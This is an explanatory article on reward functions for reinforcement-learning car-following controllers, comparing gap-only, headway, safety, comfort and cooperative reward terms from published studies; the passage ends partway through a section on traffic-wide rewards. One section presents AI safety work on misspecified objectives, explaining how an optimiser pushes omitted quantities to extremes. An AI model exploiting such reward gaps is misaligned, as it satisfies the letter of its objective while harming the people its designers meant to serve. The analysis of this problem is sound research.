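# Reward functions for learned driving: must they say how to drive as well as what to achieve?

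## What does a reward function for driving contain?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually changes its behaviour to get higher scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes uses in self-driving research that range from lane keeping to parking, racing and city navigation. Reinforcement learning is now often the second stage of training. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that first learn to copy recorded human driving and then refine the result, in many cases with reinforcement learning. They do this because copying alone lets small errors build up and offers few examples of how to recover from them.

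The reward function is the rule that produces the scores. Usually a person writes it and has to decide how much of driving to include. A short reward function might score only how well the car keeps its distance from the car ahead, or how far it gets along a route. A fuller one adds safety margins, a smooth ride, energy use, traffic law and consideration for others. Researchers disagree about how many of these additions are needed.

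### One car behind another

In *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019) used a simple simulation to train a controller for a car following another in a single lane. Ten times a second, the controller receives the state, which consists of its own speed, the gap to the car ahead, and the difference between the two speeds. It then outputs an action, which is an acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s². The simulator advances by a tenth of a second, adding a tenth of the acceleration to the car's speed and updating the gap according to the speed difference. The front car replays speeds recorded in real traffic on a Californian motorway, so it never reacts to the car behind.

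After each step, the reward function gives one number, the reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write it as R(s, a, s′), a function of the state, the action and the next state. In their notation, the return G is the sum of the rewards over a whole drive. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, here a small neural network. Its score J is the average return over the drives it produces, and training adjusts the network to raise J. Engineers in planning and control use the negative of the reward and call it a cost, so they also have to decide what to include.

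Most learning algorithms also give less weight to rewards further in the future. They multiply a reward k steps away by γ^k, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Zhu and colleagues set γ to 0.99. Their steps last 0.1 seconds, so a reward ten seconds ahead is 100 steps away and is multiplied by 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Knox and colleagues treat discounting as an aid to learning, separate from what the designer wants, and leave it out when they compare whole drives.

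Rewards for car following use four measurements. For example, a car might be travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 24 m behind another travelling at 16 m/s.

- Gap error is the actual gap minus the desired one. *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021) sets the desired gap at 1.5 seconds of travel. At 20 m/s that is 30 m, so the gap error is 24 − 30 = −6 m.
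- Time headway is the gap divided by one's own speed: 24 / 20 = 1.2 s.
- Time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed, that is, the seconds until impact if neither car changes speed: 24 / (20 − 16) = 6 s.
- Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, the usual measure of a rough ride. If the car goes from coasting at constant speed to braking at 2 m/s² within half a second, the jerk is −2 / 0.5 = −4 m/s³. The 2021 paper takes 2 m/s³ as comfortable.

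Whether 1.2 s is an acceptable headway depends on the country. Zhu and colleagues report that German guidance recommends 1.8 s, with fines starting below 0.9 s, and that Swedish police use 1 s as their threshold. They also report that several American driver-training programmes consider it hard to drive safely with a headway of less than 2 s. They found danger thresholds for TTC ranging from 1.5 to 5 s in the literature.

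Headway and TTC can also give very different measures of risk. Two cars travelling at 20 m/s with 6 m between them have a headway of 0.3 s but an infinite TTC, because the gap is not closing. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, prefer TTC as a sign of risk because a low value nearly always calls for an immediate response, while a short headway may not. However, TTC does not register the risk of tailgating when both cars are at the same speed.

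### The job and the way of doing it

Task terms in a reward measure whether the car does its assigned job, and manner terms measure how it does that job. Li and colleagues make the same division when they put task completion first and then list safety, efficiency, comfort and compliance with traffic rules as attributes for judging its quality. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) make a similar distinction for artificial agents in general, saying that a designer has to specify both what the agent should do and what it should avoid while doing it.

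The car-following reward in *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026) is a pure task term that doesn't include acceleration or jerk. It computes a target speed from the current gap, (gap − standstill distance) / desired time gap, and penalizes the square of the difference between target and actual speed, down to a fixed floor. With a standstill distance of 3 m and a time gap of 1.5 s, the target speed for the car in the example above is (24 − 3) / 1.5 = 14 m/s. The car is traveling at 20 m/s, so the reward is −36, or the floor if that is higher.

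The line between task and manner is not always sharp. In car following, keeping a 1.5-second gap is the task, but the gap is also a safety margin. Speed is a matter of efficiency in ordinary traffic and the goal in a race. The distinction is still useful because a task can be defined without specifying how to drive.

A car enters an empty 1,200 m road at 20 m/s. If it holds that speed, it arrives after 60 seconds. It could instead accelerate at 2 m/s² for five seconds, brake at 2 m/s² for ten, accelerate again for five, and go through this cycle three times. Its speed would swing between 10 and 30 m/s but average 20, so it would also arrive after 60 seconds, at the same final speed. Each switch between accelerating and braking changes the acceleration by 4 m/s². If the switch happens within a 0.1-second step, the jerk is 40 m/s³. A 1,500 kg car also loses about 600 kJ of kinetic energy each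 time it slows from 30 to 10 m/s, and the engine has to supply it again.

A reward for arriving within 60 seconds gives the two drives the same return. So does a reward of one point per metre, which gives each drive 1,200 points. Discounting makes the per-metre reward favour the lurching car, because that car covers its early metres sooner. With γ at 0.99 per tenth of a second, its discounted return is about 11 per cent higher than the steady car's.

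Learning from recordings does not remove the ambiguity. Yang and colleagues note that two planned paths can be equally far from what a human driver did, yet one may involve needless hard braking.

### What people want from a drive

Knox and colleagues list what counts in a drive and, separately, the parties with a stake in it. Matched up, and with the measures that published rewards commonly use, the lists look roughly like this:

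| What matters | Possible measure | Who is mainly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the destination | distance along the route, arrival | passengers, taxi and ride-sharing firms |
| Time spent | seconds elapsed, speed | passengers, drivers behind |
| Collisions and near misses | crash penalty, TTC, headway | passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers |
| Obeying the law | speeding, red lights, lane rules | regulators, other road users |
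| Passenger experience | acceleration, jerk, steering changes | passengers, manufacturers |
| Fuel and vehicle wear | energy used, repair costs | owners and operators |
| Effects outside the car | pollution, wear on roads | residents, governments, wider society |

A designer has to put a number on each of these and combine the numbers into one. The right combination may differ between regions with different driving cultures, and even between users of the same car. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest that the ideal might be many reward functions, or one that takes the context as an input.

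Published rewards cover much less. Abouelazm and colleagues name nine publications that omit comfort, and found that the field consistently overlooks fuel and running costs. One of the nine is *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a widely used open-source simulator of city driving. *CARLA* trained a reinforcement-learning agent in the simulator with a five-term reward. It rewarded speed and distance towards the goal, and penalised collision damage, overlap with the pavement and overlap with the opposite lane. It had no term for jerk, or for speed limits and traffic lights, which the experiments allowed every agent to ignore. That was a reasonable simplification for a first experiment, but it left the reward incomplete as an account of driving.

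### Where researchers test

Trial and error on public roads is dangerous, so most of this work takes place in simulators, often with recordings of real traffic. CARLA is a simulator with computer-generated streets. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents nuPlan, which combines 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore with a simulator that starts from those recordings. *NAVSIM* (2024) describes a benchmark in which a model produces a single four-second plan from real sensor data. A simplified simulation then calculates where the plan would lead, with surrounding traffic that does not react to it.

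Test beds differ most in whether the controller's output affects what happens next. In an open-loop test, the recorded drive continues regardless of what the controller proposes, and the tester typically measures how far the proposal differs from what the human did. In a closed-loop test, the controller's actions move the car and so change what it encounters. nuPlan offers both. Its open-loop score measures only closeness to the human path, while its closed-loop score covers collisions, progress, speed limits, time to collision and comfort. NAVSIM is in between, since it simulates the outcome of a plan but doesn't let the model respond to it.

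The open-loop version can mislead about the manner of driving. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for driving through road works, points out that replay cannot reveal a trade-off between progress and safety, because the recording has already fixed the progress. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven methods and found no significant relation between distance from the human path and closed-loop driving scores. NAVSIM's composite score predicted closed-loop scores much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90, though across only eight methods.

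### What happens to a quantity that the reward omits

A reward that scores progress but not jerk gives the same return to two drives that differ only in jerk. Real drives, however, seldom differ in jerk alone. Braking later and harder saves a little time, which raises the return. Among the drives that the learner tries, the harsh ones therefore score slightly higher, and training shifts the policy towards them as far as the controls allow. In Zhu and colleagues' set-up, acceleration can go from −3 to 3 m/s² in one step, a jerk of 60 m/s³, which is thirty times the comfortable value given above.

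The central argument for including how to drive in the reward is that a system may push whatever its reward leaves out to extremes. This argument was made before it was applied to cars. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, warned that a system whose objective depends on only some variables will often set the others "to extreme values". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) added that an agent might severely disrupt its surroundings for even a very small gain at its task. Knox and colleagues apply the argument to driving, where a reward for progress that ignores the passengers may produce high acceleration and jerk.

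Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved this intuition formally in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has L attributes, people want more of each, and a shared limit on resources forces trade-offs between them. The machine's objective includes only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. If optimisation settles at some point, every omitted attribute is then at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it a little would free some of the shared resource. That resource could go to an included attribute and raise the objective, so the optimisation could not have settled.

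Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that this outcome may not be bad, since the minimum might be tolerable. An arbitrarily large loss is guaranteed only if the possible minimum is low enough and the states that are both feasible and acceptable form a bounded set. The second condition means, roughly, that a surplus of one good can make up for the loss of another only up to a limit.

Driving fits the model only in part. Comfort and travel time do compete, but smoothness and low energy use mostly go together, so a reward for one also brings some of the other. A crash usually ends the drive and all further progress, so even a reward for progress alone gives some incentive for safety. Experiments are needed to determine how much of good driving style arises indirectly like this. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which builds on the same model, finds conditions under which even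 an objective that covers every attribute people care about can lead to disaster.

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, notes that Russell's claim is not obviously true. The claim is likely to hold when optimisation pushes the counted variables to unusual values, but it may fail when the reward only aims for ordinary ones, and a gap of 30 m is ordinary. Still, the essay's title includes reducing variance among the dangerous kinds of optimisation, and a penalty on gap error is a penalty on variation around the desired gap. A car can drive gently while keeping the gap within a metre or two of 30 m, but to keep it within a centimetre, it must copy every small change of speed in the car ahead.

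## What does a controller learn if only the gap to the car ahead is rewarded?

The simplest car-following reward penalises only the square of the gap error at every step. Suppose the car ahead drives at a constant 20 m/s and the desired gap is a fixed 30 m. The follower starts at the same speed but 45 m back, 15 m too far. It can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at up to 3 m/s².

The fastest way to reach the desired gap and stay there is to accelerate fully for 3 seconds and then brake fully for 2. The closing speed rises to 6 m/s and falls back to zero, and the follower gains 9 m while speeding up and 6 m while slowing down. It reaches 94 km/h behind a car travelling at 72 km/h. If the switch from accelerating to braking takes a single step of 0.1 seconds, the jerk is 50 m/s³, which is 25 times the comfortable value of 2 m/s³.

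A gentler controller that never accelerates or brakes at more than 1 m/s² takes about 7.7 seconds to complete the same manoeuvre. Its squared gap error, added up over time, is 668 m²s, compared with 468 m²s for the harsh drive. This reward therefore penalises the gentle drive 43 per cent more, and training will move the policy away from it.

Whether the harsh drive is also dangerous depends on the desired gap. At the moment of the switch the gap is 36 m, so the time to collision is 6 seconds, which is longer than any danger threshold in the literature. If the desired gap were 10 m, the same manoeuvre would reduce the time to collision to 2.7 seconds.

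### The exact optimum

The five-second drive is the quickest, but it does not quite minimise the squared error. Finding the exact minimum is a classic exercise in control theory called Fuller's problem, after its discoverer. Lokutsievskiy and Zelikin (2025), in *Finsler and sub-Finsler geodesics with chattering*, set out the solution for equal limits in both directions. The control stays at full strength until the moment of arrival, and it changes direction infinitely many times before then. Each interval between switches is shorter than the last by a constant factor μ, the root between 0 and 1 of

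μ⁴ − 3μ³ − 4μ² − 3μ + 1 = 0,

which is about 0.242. The errors shrink by μ², or about 0.059. A car that starts 15 m too far back therefore ends up 88 cm too close, then 5 cm too far back, then 3 mm too close, and so on.

The controller overshoots because the penalty grows with the square of the gap error. An error of 15 m is penalised at 225 per second, while an error of 88 cm is penalised at less than 1. Arriving with some speed left over shortens the time spent at large errors and adds only a small penalty for the overshoot. This reduces the total penalty by only about a third of one per cent compared with arriving without overshooting.

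*Planar tilting maneuver of a spacecraft* (2015) expresses the same solution in the form of a feedback rule. A curve divides the possible combinations of position and speed into two regions. The controller applies its maximum input in one direction in the first region and in the opposite direction in the second. A policy that observes the gap error and closing speed therefore has enough information to drive this way.

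A real controller could carry out only the start of the sequence. With acceleration and braking both limited to 2.5 m/s², the intervals between switches last 3.1, 0.76, 0.18 and 0.04 seconds, and a controller that acts ten times a second is too slow for the last. A learning algorithm may also never find an improvement as small as a third of one per cent. It is much more likely to find the pattern of full acceleration followed by full braking, which has a large advantage over gentle driving.

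### A target in seconds instead of metres

Many controllers aim for a time headway, so the desired gap grows with speed. This changes how they drive, even though the reward still contains only a gap error.

Suppose the follower holds its gap at exactly d + hv, where d is the standstill distance, h the headway and v its own speed. The gap changes at a rate equal to the leader's speed minus the follower's, and the desired gap changes at h times the follower's acceleration a. The two rates have to be equal, so

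a = (leader's speed − own speed) / h.

With a fixed distance, exact tracking instead requires the follower to match the leader's speed at every moment, and so to copy every acceleration. Besselink and Johansson (2017) derive both results in *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons*, and describe the headway rule as a first-order filter, which smooths the leader's movements before the follower repeats them.

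If the leader brakes at 3 m/s² for one second, a follower tracking a fixed distance has to brake equally hard at the same moment. A follower tracking a 2-second headway builds up to only 1.2 m/s² of braking, which then fades over the next few seconds. Its jerk never exceeds 1.5 m/s³, which is within the comfortable range, although the reward has no comfort term.

The headway target also partly improves the catch-up manoeuvre. A follower that is 15 m beyond a 2-second headway can reach its target after 2.4 seconds of full acceleration, because the desired gap grows as it speeds up. To track the target exactly from then on, the follower brakes at 2.4 m/s² and smoothly eases off. It never overshoots the target gap, and the rapid switching disappears. However, the follower still starts with full acceleration, and the change to braking still produces a jerk of 44 m/s³ if it happens in one time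 step.

### Lines of cars

The choice of target matters more when many cars follow one another. A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance, such as a tap on the brakes, stays bounded as it passes from car to car. Besselink and Johansson's definition requires the same bound to hold for any number of cars.

Suppose the leader's speed swings by 2 m/s above and below its average every ten seconds. If each follower keeps exactly a 2-second headway, its speed swings about 0.62 times as much as that of the car ahead, so the fifth follower's speed varies by only 0.19 m/s. If each follower instead keeps a fixed distance exactly, every car's speed swings by the full 2 m/s.

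Better control does not solve this problem. Besselink and Johansson cite a proof that, with a fixed distance, no linear controller can damp disturbances if it measures only the car directly ahead. A smooth neural network is not linear, but it behaves much like a linear controller for small disturbances around a steady speed. *On Constant Distance Spacing Policies for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2019) notes that string stability with a fixed distance requires more information, for example from the vehicle at the head of the line. It adds that engineers still want fixed distances because these fit the most cars on the road.

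A headway target does not guarantee stability either. *Analysis and experimental validation of decentralized controllers for delayed spacing policies* (2025) proves that when controllers exactly track a headway rule that includes a delay, the line of cars is string stable if and only if the headway is at least twice the delay. A half-second delay thus requires a headway of at least one second, however the controllers are tuned. The choice of target in a gap-only reward therefore already determines part of how the car drives.

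### An early learned controller

Desjardins (2009), in the master's thesis *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, trained a car-following controller with a reward based almost entirely on headway. The controller earned 50 points for each step within 0.1 seconds of a 2-second headway and 5 points in a slightly wider band. It lost points outside that band, including 100 for a headway below half a second, which counted as a crash. When it was too far back, it earned up to one point for closing in, a form of reward shaping (extra reward that guides learning). The reward had no term for acceleration or jerk.

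Every quarter of a second, the controller chose between full throttle, full braking and neither. Its only inputs were the headway and how fast the headway was changing. Desjardins ran the training ten times, with up to 5,000 practice drives in each run, and kept the best policy. In the test, the car ahead sped up to 20 m/s, slowed to 7 m/s and later returned to 20 m/s.

The average headway was 1.89 seconds, close to the target. But when the leader slowed down, the headway shrank to 1.40 seconds, and the follower then braked at about 6 m/s², much harder than the leader. In a long line of cars, braking that gets harder from one car to the next can bring traffic to a halt. Behind a leader at constant speed, the follower alternated between full throttle and coasting. Desjardins calls this "near-optimal", which is correct for that reward and those three actions.

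Desjardins then added the leader's acceleration, sent by radio, as a third input and left the reward unchanged. The hardest braking fell to about 3 m/s², the shortest headway rose to 1.56 seconds and the average to 1.96. Much of the harsh braking therefore seems to have come from missing information, because a follower that detects braking only through a shrinking gap starts late and has to brake harder. A comfort term would have penalised the hard braking, but it could not have given the controller an earlier warning. Desjardins also suspects that the controller had too little practice with braking, because the leader seldom braked during training. The comparison uses a single follower and the best of ten runs in each condition, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

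### Targets recorded from people

A designer can also take the target from a human driver. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2019), in *Human-Like Autonomous Car-Following Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used recordings of driving on expressways and freeways in Shanghai. Their simulation replayed the movements of the car in front, and the reward measured how closely the learner matched the human driver who had followed it. For each of 20 drivers, they trained a separate model on 70 stretches of driving and tested it on another 30.

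They tried two rewards, one based on the logarithm of the relative error in the gap and the other on the logarithm of the relative error in speed. (The paper prints both without a minus sign, presumably by mistake, since that would reward large errors.) With a logarithm, every tenfold reduction in the error adds the same amount to the reward, so the incentive to match the human more exactly doesn't weaken as the error shrinks.

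The best model used the speed reward and allowed for a reaction delay of one second. On stretches not used in training, its error was 18 per cent for the gap and 5 per cent for speed. It matched the human gaps more closely than the models trained on the gap itself.

Rewarding a controller for matching recorded driving can teach it good manners that nobody has written down. The Shanghai drivers were mostly gentle, with an average acceleration or braking of 0.34 m/s² and an average headway of 1.94 seconds. A controller that reproduced their driving exactly would be just as gentle, and it would also pick up their personal styles. Models trained on cautious drivers had an average gap error of 23 per cent when tested on other cautious drivers, and 27 per cent on aggressive ones.

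The recordings also contain bad driving, with gaps as small as 16 cm and headways as short as 0.43 seconds. Zhu and colleagues say their method does not address safety or human error in the data, and they leave safety to a separate collision-avoidance system.

An approximate match also guarantees much less than an exact one. A follower that alternates between accelerating and braking at 3 m/s² every tenth of a second can stay within 0.15 m/s of a human driving at a steady 10 m/s. Its speed error is then at most 1.5 per cent, well below the best model's 5 per cent, but its jerk is 60 m/s³. Zhu and colleagues compared the models on gaps and speeds, which would not reveal such a rough ride.

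### How the penalty is written

Small additions to a gap reward can have less effect than expected. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Driving Decision and Control for Automated Lane Change Behavior*, write that a good car-following module should keep acceleration within a comfortable range. Their reward adds a penalty for the absolute difference in speed between the two cars to the penalty for absolute gap error, but it does not penalise acceleration.

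The speed term discourages overshooting but does not make the 15 m catch-up any gentler. Closing speed added up over time equals the distance closed, which is 15 m for every drive that doesn't overshoot, so the penalty is the same for the harsh and gentle drives. Squaring the speed difference would penalize the harsh drive more, with a total of 60 against 39 for the gentle one.

Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, compared squared and absolute penalties in the same car-following task. The follower could accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at up to 3 m/s², and its target headway was one second. It started 5 m too far back and 5 m/s slower than a leader moving at constant speed. Both rewards penalised the commanded acceleration and the jerk as well as the gap error, so the study did not test a gap-only reward.

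With squared penalties, the follower drove smoothly but settled 27 cm from the desired gap, while with absolute penalties it settled within 3 mm of it but its jerk had sharp peaks.

The remaining 27 cm error was a failure of learning, since a numerical optimiser given the same squared reward reduced the error to less than a thousandth of a millimetre. The learned policy's total penalty was only 1.3 per cent worse than the optimiser's, so the policy had little left to gain. On Wang and colleagues' scale, the penalty per step for a 27 cm error is about 0.0001 if the error is squared and 0.006 if its absolute value is used. Such a small squared penalty also makes a controller trained on squared gap error less likely to learn the fine switching in Fuller's problem.

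The peaks in jerk have a similar explanation. A car can raise its acceleration by 2 m/s² in one step of 0.1 seconds, with a jerk of 20 m/s³, or over ten steps, with a jerk of 2 m/s³. A penalty on absolute jerk totals 20 in both cases, while a penalty on squared jerk totals 400 for the sudden change and 40 for the gradual one. A reward that penalizes absolute jerk can therefore do little to prevent sudden changes.

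Wang and colleagues kept the squared penalties and added another for gap error that builds up over time. Two versions of this brought the final error below 1 cm with only small fluctuations in jerk.

Single-gap targets are still in use. In *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (July 2026), the car-following term sets a target gap of 10 m plus the distance travelled in 2 seconds. Below the free-flow speed, the term's penalty for missing the target speed equals the squared gap error divided by four, so it has the smoothing effect of a headway target. The full reward adds terms for collision risk and lane position, but none for comfort.

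In four simulated scenarios, the controller still drove more gently than a conventional rule-based one. Its mean squared acceleration was between 0.6 and 1.3, compared with 1.6 to 3.7 for the rule-based controller, and its shortest time to collision was about 9 seconds, compared with less than 5 for the rule-based controller. A ride can therefore be fairly gentle without a comfort term, but the test was easy, because in three of the four scenarios the other cars held constant speeds of 7 m/s or less. Mean squared acceleration also doesn't measure jerk, since a car that switches between +1 and −1 m/s² at every step gets the same score as one that accelerates steadily at 1 m/s².

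## What changes when safety, efficiency and comfort are added to a car-following reward?

With a gap-only reward, a car drives gently only if the chosen target happens to favour it. More commonly, researchers add safety, efficiency and comfort to the reward as separate terms. Zhu and colleagues proposed a widely reused version in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control* (posted in 2019; revised for a journal in 2020). Jiang, Choi and Sun (2024) adopted all three of its terms in *Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*. They note that most rewards for learned cruise control have become similar because researchers want much the same things from it.

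### Three terms with equal weights

The reward is the sum of three terms, each with a weight of 1:

- Safety is ln(TTC / 4) if the time to collision is between 0 and 4 seconds, and 0 otherwise.
- Efficiency is exp(−(ln h − 0.4226)² / (2 × 0.4365²)) / (0.4365 h √(2π)), where h is the time headway.
- Comfort is −jerk² / 3600.

The logarithm makes the safety penalty grow without limit as a collision approaches. Each halving of the TTC, from 4 seconds to 2 or from 2 to 1, lowers the reward by another 0.69 points. Above 4 seconds the term is zero, so the car gains nothing from a larger margin. In 2019 Zhu and colleagues set this cutoff at 7 seconds, because only a tenth of the TTC values in their traffic recordings were lower. For the journal version they tried cutoffs from 1 to 9 seconds, saw little difference and chose 4.

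The journal version also lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.90, so a reward four seconds ahead counts for only 1.5 per cent of its value. A penalty for crashing would therefore hardly affect what the car does four seconds before the crash, whereas the TTC term applies as soon as the danger arises.

For the efficiency term, Zhu and colleagues fitted a skewed bell curve (a lognormal distribution) to the headways in their recordings of human driving and used its height as the reward. The curve peaks at 1.26 seconds, where the reward is 0.66, and falls towards zero on both sides. This most common headway is shorter than the human average of 1.61 seconds, so the reward trains the car to follow more closely than people do on average. Zhu and colleagues count this as efficiency because shorter headways fit more cars on the road.

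The same term also discourages tailgating at equal speeds, giving a reward of only 0.003 at a headway of 0.3 seconds. The TTC term misses this case.

The comfort term divides squared jerk by the square of 60 m/s³, the largest jerk the simulated car can produce. Switching from full acceleration to full braking in one step therefore lowers the reward by one point, more than the efficiency term can ever add. Mild roughness is barely penalised: a jerk of 2 m/s³, the comfortable limit, lowers the reward by about 0.001.

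Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s is 24 m behind another travelling at 16 m/s and starts to brake with a jerk of −4 m/s³. Its time to collision (TTC) is 6 seconds, which brings no safety penalty. Its headway of 1.2 seconds adds 0.655 to the reward and the jerk subtracts 0.004, for a total of 0.65. With the original 7-second TTC limit, the safety term would have been −0.15 and the total 0.50.

In the second moment, the gap is 12 m, the car ahead is travelling at 12 m/s, and the follower goes from coasting to full braking in a single step. The reward is −1.08, the sum of −0.98 for the TTC of 1.5 seconds, 0.15 for the headway of 0.6 seconds and −0.25 for the jerk of −30 m/s³. Hard braking is still worthwhile, because the jerk penalty applies once, while the penalty for a low TTC recurs at every step until the car slows down.

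### How the controller drove

The recordings cover 45 minutes of afternoon traffic on a motorway near San Francisco in April 2005. Zhu and colleagues extracted 1,341 stretches of car following, each longer than 15 seconds, and kept 403 of them for testing. They compared the learned controller with the human drivers and with model predictive control (MPC), a standard engineering method. At each step, their MPC controller computed the best accelerations for the next second and applied only the first. It minimised the sum of the squares of the speed difference, the jerk and the gap's deviation from a 1.2-second headway.

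| | Learned controller | MPC | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean headway (s) | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.61 |
| Mean jerk (m/s³) | 0.63 | 0.70 | 1.73 |
| Computing time for the 403 tests (s) | 20.7 | 5,305.9 | – |

The learned controller also had higher TTC values than both. For the 2019 version, Zhu and colleagues reported that TTC fell below 5 seconds at some point in about 8 per cent of the controller's drives and nearly 35 per cent of the human drivers'.

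The comparison with human drivers somewhat overstates the learned controller's advantage, because in the simulation the controller knew every gap and speed exactly and could change its acceleration without delay. The comparison with MPC is more informative about the reward. MPC had no TTC term and no curve fitted to human headways, yet its headway and jerk were almost the same as the learned controller's. In this task, a gap target with penalties for speed difference and jerk seems to achieve most of what the three-term reward does, although MPC needed about 250 times as much computing time.

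Part of the safety came from outside the reward. In the journal version, a safety check overrides the network with full braking when the gap is too small to avoid a crash, assuming the car ahead brakes fully and the following car takes one second to react. Zhu and colleagues counted 447 collisions in 3,000 practice drives without the check, and none in training or testing with it.

The required gap is v + (v² − u²) / 6, in metres, where v is the follower's speed and u the leader's. At 20 m/s and a headway of 1.26 seconds, the check therefore intervenes once the follower is closing at 0.8 m/s, when the TTC is still above 30 seconds. Above 18 m/s, it always intervenes before the TTC falls to 4 seconds. At 10 m/s, the TTC can fall that low first only if the follower is closing at more than 6 m/s. The TTC term can therefore influence little, which may be why changing its limit made so little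 difference.

In *SAINT-ACC*, Das and Won (2021) found a clearer effect when they varied the limit in simulations of a motorway with a slip road. Lower limits raised average traffic speed but led to more near-collisions. They therefore trained a second learner to adjust the limit between 0 and 10 seconds as traffic changed.

### Why a small weight can matter more than a large one

Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2021) used a similar reward in *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*, with weights of 1 for safety, 0.5 for the gap and 0.004 for jerk. It penalises jerk 3.6 times as heavily as the reward used by Zhu and colleagues, even though they gave comfort the same weight as safety.

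The two rewards scale jerk differently before squaring it. Zhu and colleagues divide it by 60 m/s³, the most extreme value possible, while Hart and colleagues divide it by 2 m/s³, the comfortable value. After weighting, the penalty is 0.00028 × jerk² in the first reward and 0.001 × jerk² in the second.

The other terms differ too. Hart and colleagues base their safety term on a braking value, b, equal to the closing speed squared divided by the gap. This is twice the deceleration strictly needed to avoid hitting a car ahead that holds a constant speed. If b exceeds a comfortable 2 m/s², the penalty is tanh((b − 2) / 9), which never exceeds 1. They found that capping the penalty made learning more stable. Their gap term is a bell curve that peaks when the gap equals 2 m plus the distance travelled in 1.5 seconds.

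For the two moments above, the weighted terms are as follows:

| | Early braking: Zhu and colleagues | Early braking: Hart and colleagues | Emergency: Zhu and colleagues | Emergency: Hart and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0 | 0 | −0.98 | −0.35 |
| Gap or headway | 0.655 | 0.441 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Jerk | −0.004 | −0.016 | −0.25 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.65 | 0.43 | −1.08 | −1.03 |

The two rewards give nearly equal totals for the emergency, but most of the penalty comes from the low TTC in one and from the sudden braking in the other.

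A better way to compare rewards is to calculate how much of one quantity offsets a given amount of another. At 20 m/s, Zhu and colleagues' reward penalises a headway of 0.6 seconds, relative to the ideal headway, as much per step as a jerk of 43 m/s³. In Hart and colleagues' reward, the equivalent jerk is 16 m/s³. A designer who copies the weights but changes a formula can shift this balance without noticing. For example, Jiang and colleagues print the jerk term with the range of accelerations as its divisor. For a range of −3 to 3 m/s², that divides squared jerk by 36 instead of 3,600, so the same weight penalises jerk a hundred times as heavily.

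The shape of a reward term can also affect comfort. A reward based only on the gap favours catching up at full acceleration. Hart and colleagues made their gap reward fall off slowly for large gaps, so that a car far behind gains little extra reward by rushing. They report that this shape gave the smoothest approach of those they tried.

The desired time gap also affects how smoothly a controller drives. Three controllers were trained with the same reward weights but with desired gaps of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. The 1.0-second controller accelerated and braked harder than the 2.0-second one, because a short gap leaves less room to respond gently.

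When a simulated leader braked to a halt at 9 m/s², the follower using the learned controller stopped safely, braking at no more than about 5 m/s². In a line of five such followers, speed changes shrank from each car to the next. However, the controller had only a small advantage over older methods. On a drive recorded in Italy, the Intelligent Driver Model, a conventional car-following formula, earned 98 per cent as much reward, although nobody had tuned it for that reward.

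### Counting the car behind

All these terms concern the controlled car and the one ahead of it. A car that brakes sharply to restore its own headway may endanger the car behind, but the reward does not penalize that danger. *Bilateral Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Better-than-human Car-following* (Shi, Ai and colleagues, 2022) added the TTC and headway of the vehicle behind to Zhu and colleagues' reward, with the same formulas and weights. If that vehicle's TTC falls to 2 seconds, the controlled car loses 0.69 points per step.

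The test used ten vehicles on a simulated single-lane loop, five of them under learned control. With the training method unchanged, the two extra terms lowered average jerk from 0.215 to 0.173 m/s³ and raised average time to collision from 21.0 to 22.4 seconds. Average headway also grew, from 1.26 to 1.73 seconds, so the road carried fewer cars. In a second test, behind a leader whose speed oscillated, the safety score improved but jerk nearly doubled, from 0.352 to 0.650 m/s³.

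Shi, Ai and colleagues got the best results after also changing the training method. Jerk in the second test then fell to 0.057 m/s³ and the headway to 1.18 seconds. Some of the improvement therefore came from the training rather than the reward.

The bilateral controller could also observe the gap to the car behind and that car's relative speed, which the original controller could not, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of this extra information from that of the changed reward. Extra information alone can make a controller much gentler, as the radio signal did in Desjardins's experiment.

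### Counting the whole stream of traffic

The next step was to reward a car for its effect on many other vehicles. *Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes this as building altruism into the control objective. In *SAINT-ACC*, Das and Won summed the time-to-collision (TTC) penalty over all vehicles on a stretch of road and included average delay in the reward.

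The largest project of this kind is CIRCLES, a research consortium that includes the University of California, Berkeley. It aimed to save fuel by damping stop-and-go waves, in which drivers repeatedly brake and accelerate although nothing blocks the road. A controlled car can leave a larger gap, so that it brakes less when the car ahead brakes and the drivers behind it can keep a steadier speed.

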